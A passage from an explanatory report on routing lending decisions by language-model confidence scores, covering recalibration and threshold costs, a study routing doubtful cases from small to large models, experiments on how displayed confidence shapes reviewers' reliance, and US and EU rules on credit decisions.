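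Combining several scores may not help. Althoubi's formula with six signals raised AUROC by an average of 0.012 over agreement alone when the test included the questions used to fit it. On the other four question sets, there was no improvement. The formula's calibration also depended on the model. A version fitted to Gemma 3 and applied to Olmo 3 had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3. A lender would therefore have to refit any such combination when it changed models.

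## Confidence thresholds, human review and the rules on lending

A routing rule turns a confidence score into an action. When a record arrives, the lender's software can apply the rule in five steps:

1. It checks that the record is valid and that its fields agree. A record that fails goes to a person.
2. It converts the stated confidence into a recalibrated probability that the decision is right.
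3. It compares that probability with the threshold for this kind of decision. Approvals need a higher threshold than declines if defaults are the costlier mistake.
4. It carries out the decision if the probability is above the threshold and otherwise sends the file to a reviewer.
5. It logs the record, the score and the model version. It also sends a small random sample of the automated files to a reviewer, so that the lender can keep checking the mapping.

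In the record at the start, a model approved a loan with a stated confidence of 0.95. If the same model had produced the invented batch of 100 decisions, that 0.95 would recalibrate to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.90, a person would then review the file, whereas without recalibration the software would have approved the loan.

### What each threshold costs

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, a review costs £100 and reviewers are always right. Both costs are half those in the earlier example, so the threshold is still 0.90. The batch contains only two stated values, which leaves the lender three possible rules:

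| Files automated | Wrong automated decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| The 80 with a stated 0.95 | 12 (15%) | £12,000 | £2,000 | £14,000 |
| All 100 | 20 (20%) | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |

A lender that trusts the raw score of 0.95 pays £14,000. A lender that uses the recalibrated scores, both below 0.90, sends every file to a reviewer and pays £10,000.

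Because the 80 files share one score, no threshold can bring the error rate among automated files below 15%. The lender needs a second signal that separates those files. Suppose it runs the model again, and the new decision differs on 20 of the 80 files, including 8 of the 12 wrong ones. If the software sends those 20 to a reviewer as well, 60 automated files remain with 4 errors, a rate of about 7%. The total falls to £8,000, plus the small cost of the extra runs.

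Reviewers' mistakes lower the threshold, as shown earlier. If reviewers are wrong on more than 5% of files, the threshold falls below 0.85, and the lender would save money by automating the 80 files even though 15% of those decisions are wrong.

### A routing test on student answers

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested a similar rule at Khan Academy, an online education organisation, with a larger model in place of the human reviewer. The test used 1,200 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot. A small model made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had met a given criterion. Three experts judged each one, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

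The small model returned a JSON record with a short reason, then the decision, then a confidence number from 0 to 100. Numbers at the start of the field names kept the fields in that order. The last field's description defined this number as the probability that "your scoring judgment is correct".

Burleigh paired each small model with a larger one from the same developer and tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Burleigh measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a model agrees with the experts no more than expected by chance and 1 when it agrees perfectly. For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. No threshold achieved this for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa. In the table, "routed" means that the larger model decided only the doubtful cases.

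| Small and large model | AUROC of stated confidence | Threshold | Sent to large model | Kappa: small alone | Kappa: routed | Kappa: large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

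The savings are relative to using the larger model for every decision. Median response times also fell, by 61% to 82%.

The three small models reported confidence very differently. Haiku's scores separated right from wrong decisions well and were close to its actual accuracy, with an ECE of 0.042. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so nearly half its decisions went to the larger model, and these referrals used up much of the saving. Flash-Lite reported only three different values, all close to 100%, which left few useful thresholds. Flash-Lite's pair was the only one in which routing clearly lowered agreement compared with the larger model alone.

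Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether routing works. The kappas only partly support this. Routing closed about 92% of the gap between the small and large model for GPT, 61% for Gemini and 53% for Claude. The Claude pair came within 0.02 of the larger model's kappa mainly because Haiku was already close to it. Haiku alone had a higher kappa than the routed GPT pair (0.783 compared with 0.763) and cost less ($1.64 per 1,000 decisions compared with about $3.54). Before building a routing system, a lender should check whether a better single model would be cheaper.

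The doubtful cases were hard for the larger models too. On the 139 decisions that went from Haiku to Opus, Opus had a kappa of only 0.471. Haiku's confidence was also less informative on difficult cases, with an AUROC of 0.876 where the three experts agreed and 0.620 where they disagreed. If loan files behave the same way, reviewers will make more mistakes on referred files than on typical ones. A lender should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on referred files.

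Grading a conversation against a criterion is much more like checking a loan file against a written lending policy than predicting whether a borrower will default, because the grader can find the evidence for the right answer in the text. The study also covered only four mathematics problems and one wording of the confidence question.

### How a displayed confidence affects reviewers

A reviewer who always accepts the model's decision adds cost without correcting any errors. In the invented batch, suppose the lender trusts the raw scores and its reviewers accept all 20 referred decisions, 8 of which are wrong. The lender then pays £12,000 for the automated errors, £8,000 for the errors that reviewers let through and £2,000 for the reviews. The total is £22,000, which is more than automating everything would cost. The information on the reviewer's screen can make this outcome more or less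 likely.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several displays in an experiment with 272 members of the public. Participants read a table of facts about a Californian and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most also saw a prediction from a conventional machine-learning model, which was right on 32 of the 40 scored tasks.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
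|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall accuracy figure didn't help much, presumably because it is the same for every case, so people can't use it to tell which predictions to doubt.

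*Beyond Predictions* first reported these results. Several of the same researchers later applied them to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). That paper's abstract says that showing accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, but doesn't mention that showing plain confidence helped too. The one-point difference between those two groups is smaller than its margin of error, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either display.

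Behzad and colleagues chose the model's eight errors so that half came with low confidence and half with high confidence. People who saw confidence or similar-case accuracy alongside the prediction accepted fewer of the low-confidence errors than people who saw only the prediction, but more of the high-confidence ones. The abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* calls similar-case accuracy especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In the original results, people shown similar-case accuracy accepted such errors slightly less often than people shown plain confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

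A lender that recalibrates by stated value already has a simple version of similar-case accuracy. In the invented batch, a reviewer could see "right on 68 of 80 past files with this score" instead of the raw 0.95. Also matching files on a characteristic such as employment type would make the past files more similar to the current one but leave fewer of them.

A misleading confidence label can remove most of the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low, but by only 2 points on the seven where the labels were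 reversed. Participants tended to follow wrong advice labelled high confidence and to reject right advice labelled low confidence.

The first group of labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, separated right from wrong advice perfectly. Real confidence scores don't, so the 20-point gain is close to a best case. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI predictions raised participants' accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the display, but adding probabilities or explanations made no significant difference. Accuracy differed by up to seven points between displays, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

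### Experiments with loan specialists and medical images

In the most relevant experiment for a lender, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some participants saw no AI output, some saw a score from a model trained on repayment data, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

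Specialists who saw the 50% cut-off did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and decided about 7% faster. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

Less information led to better decisions because the display grouped cases that people tend to misjudge with cases that they get right. A specialist who distrusts the score might deny an application at 55%, even though the score, used properly, would favour approving it. If the screen shows only "above 50%", that application looks the same as one at 90%, and the specialist is more likely to approve it.

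The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A 50% cut-off was the natural choice because both kinds were equally bad for the participants. In the earlier example, a default cost £8,000 and wrongly declining a borrower cost £1,000, so someone who knew only the probability of default $q$ should approve when $8000q < 1000(1-q)$, or when $q$ is below about 11%. A lender that copied the 50% cut-off would encourage its reviewers to approve many loans that lose money on average.

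In this experiment, the applications contained no useful information about repayment that the score didn't already reflect. The gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the full score and the best possible accuracy, so they would have gained about 6 more points by always following the signal. A real underwriter can phone an applicant or ask for documents, and might lose more from not seeing the full score.

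The medical evidence is similar. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of showing an AI's uncertainty about skin-cancer images. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, but the AI alone was more accurate than participants were even with its help. Using the AI raised people's accuracy on the cases it got right and lowered it on those it got wrong, so they weren't catching its errors.

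None of these experiments showed loan officers a language model's stated confidence. CredWise, the lending prototype described earlier, gives reviewers a recalibrated probability of default with the main risk factors and relevant policy text. Tiwari tested its components, but not how reviewers used them. Behzad and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a loan officer may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults.

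A lender can test its reviewers by adding to their queue past files for which the right decision is known and the model's decision is wrong. The share of these errors that reviewers correct directly measures how effective the review is. Asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the model's, as Fregosi and colleagues did, would also show how often seeing it changes their minds, and in which direction.

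### US rules on reasons for denial

The main US and EU rules that apply to these records affect what a lender can do with the fields, but none of them sets a numerical standard for calibration, such as a maximum ECE.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty also covers decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB warns in a footnote that explanations produced after a decision only approximate the model.

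The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that didn't repeal the Act or the regulation. The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the changes concern claims of unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

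*CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a summary by another law firm, Goodwin, explains that a lender can't just tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. By the same logic, "high risk" or "confidence below 0.90" wouldn't be a sufficient reason. The lender must give its real reasons, such as a high ratio of debt to income. A model's own list of reasons needs checking, since one model in the mortgage audit described earlier cited credit histories that weren't in the files.

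### US guidance on model risk

Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which replaced their 2011 guidance. It recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. It sets no error limits of its own, but says that a bank may need to recalibrate a model whose errors exceed the bank's limits.

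The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is left to choose controls for such systems under its general risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

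If a lender routes loans by a language model's confidence, the guidance could therefore cover only part of its system. The language model is generative, so it would fall outside. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A recalibration curve fitted to the language model's scores might meet that definition. A conventional model that estimates the probability of default would also meet it.

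*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC said that the regulators planned a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

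### EU rules on credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The obligations for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in the technical standards and in the appointment of national authorities. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses the postponement covers.

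A system already in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that replaces its language model after that date might therefore have to comply, depending on how regulators interpret a significant change.

The Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their developers to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't define "appropriate" as a number or require a measure of calibration, though the delayed standards could add detail. The Act will also require a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which the experiments on displayed confidence measured.

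EU data protection law already restricts automated lending decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the lender must then let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 would normally cover an automatic decline under a routing rule.

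The EU Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would meet payment obligations and supplied it to lenders, who made the final decisions. The court ruled that calculating this probability is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court didn't specify how accurate or well calibrated the probability must be.

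The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells lenders a risk level or confidence score generated by a language model. If the lender runs the model itself, the question is whether its reviewers really make the decisions. The lender would find that hard to show if they accepted the model's decision on almost every referred file.
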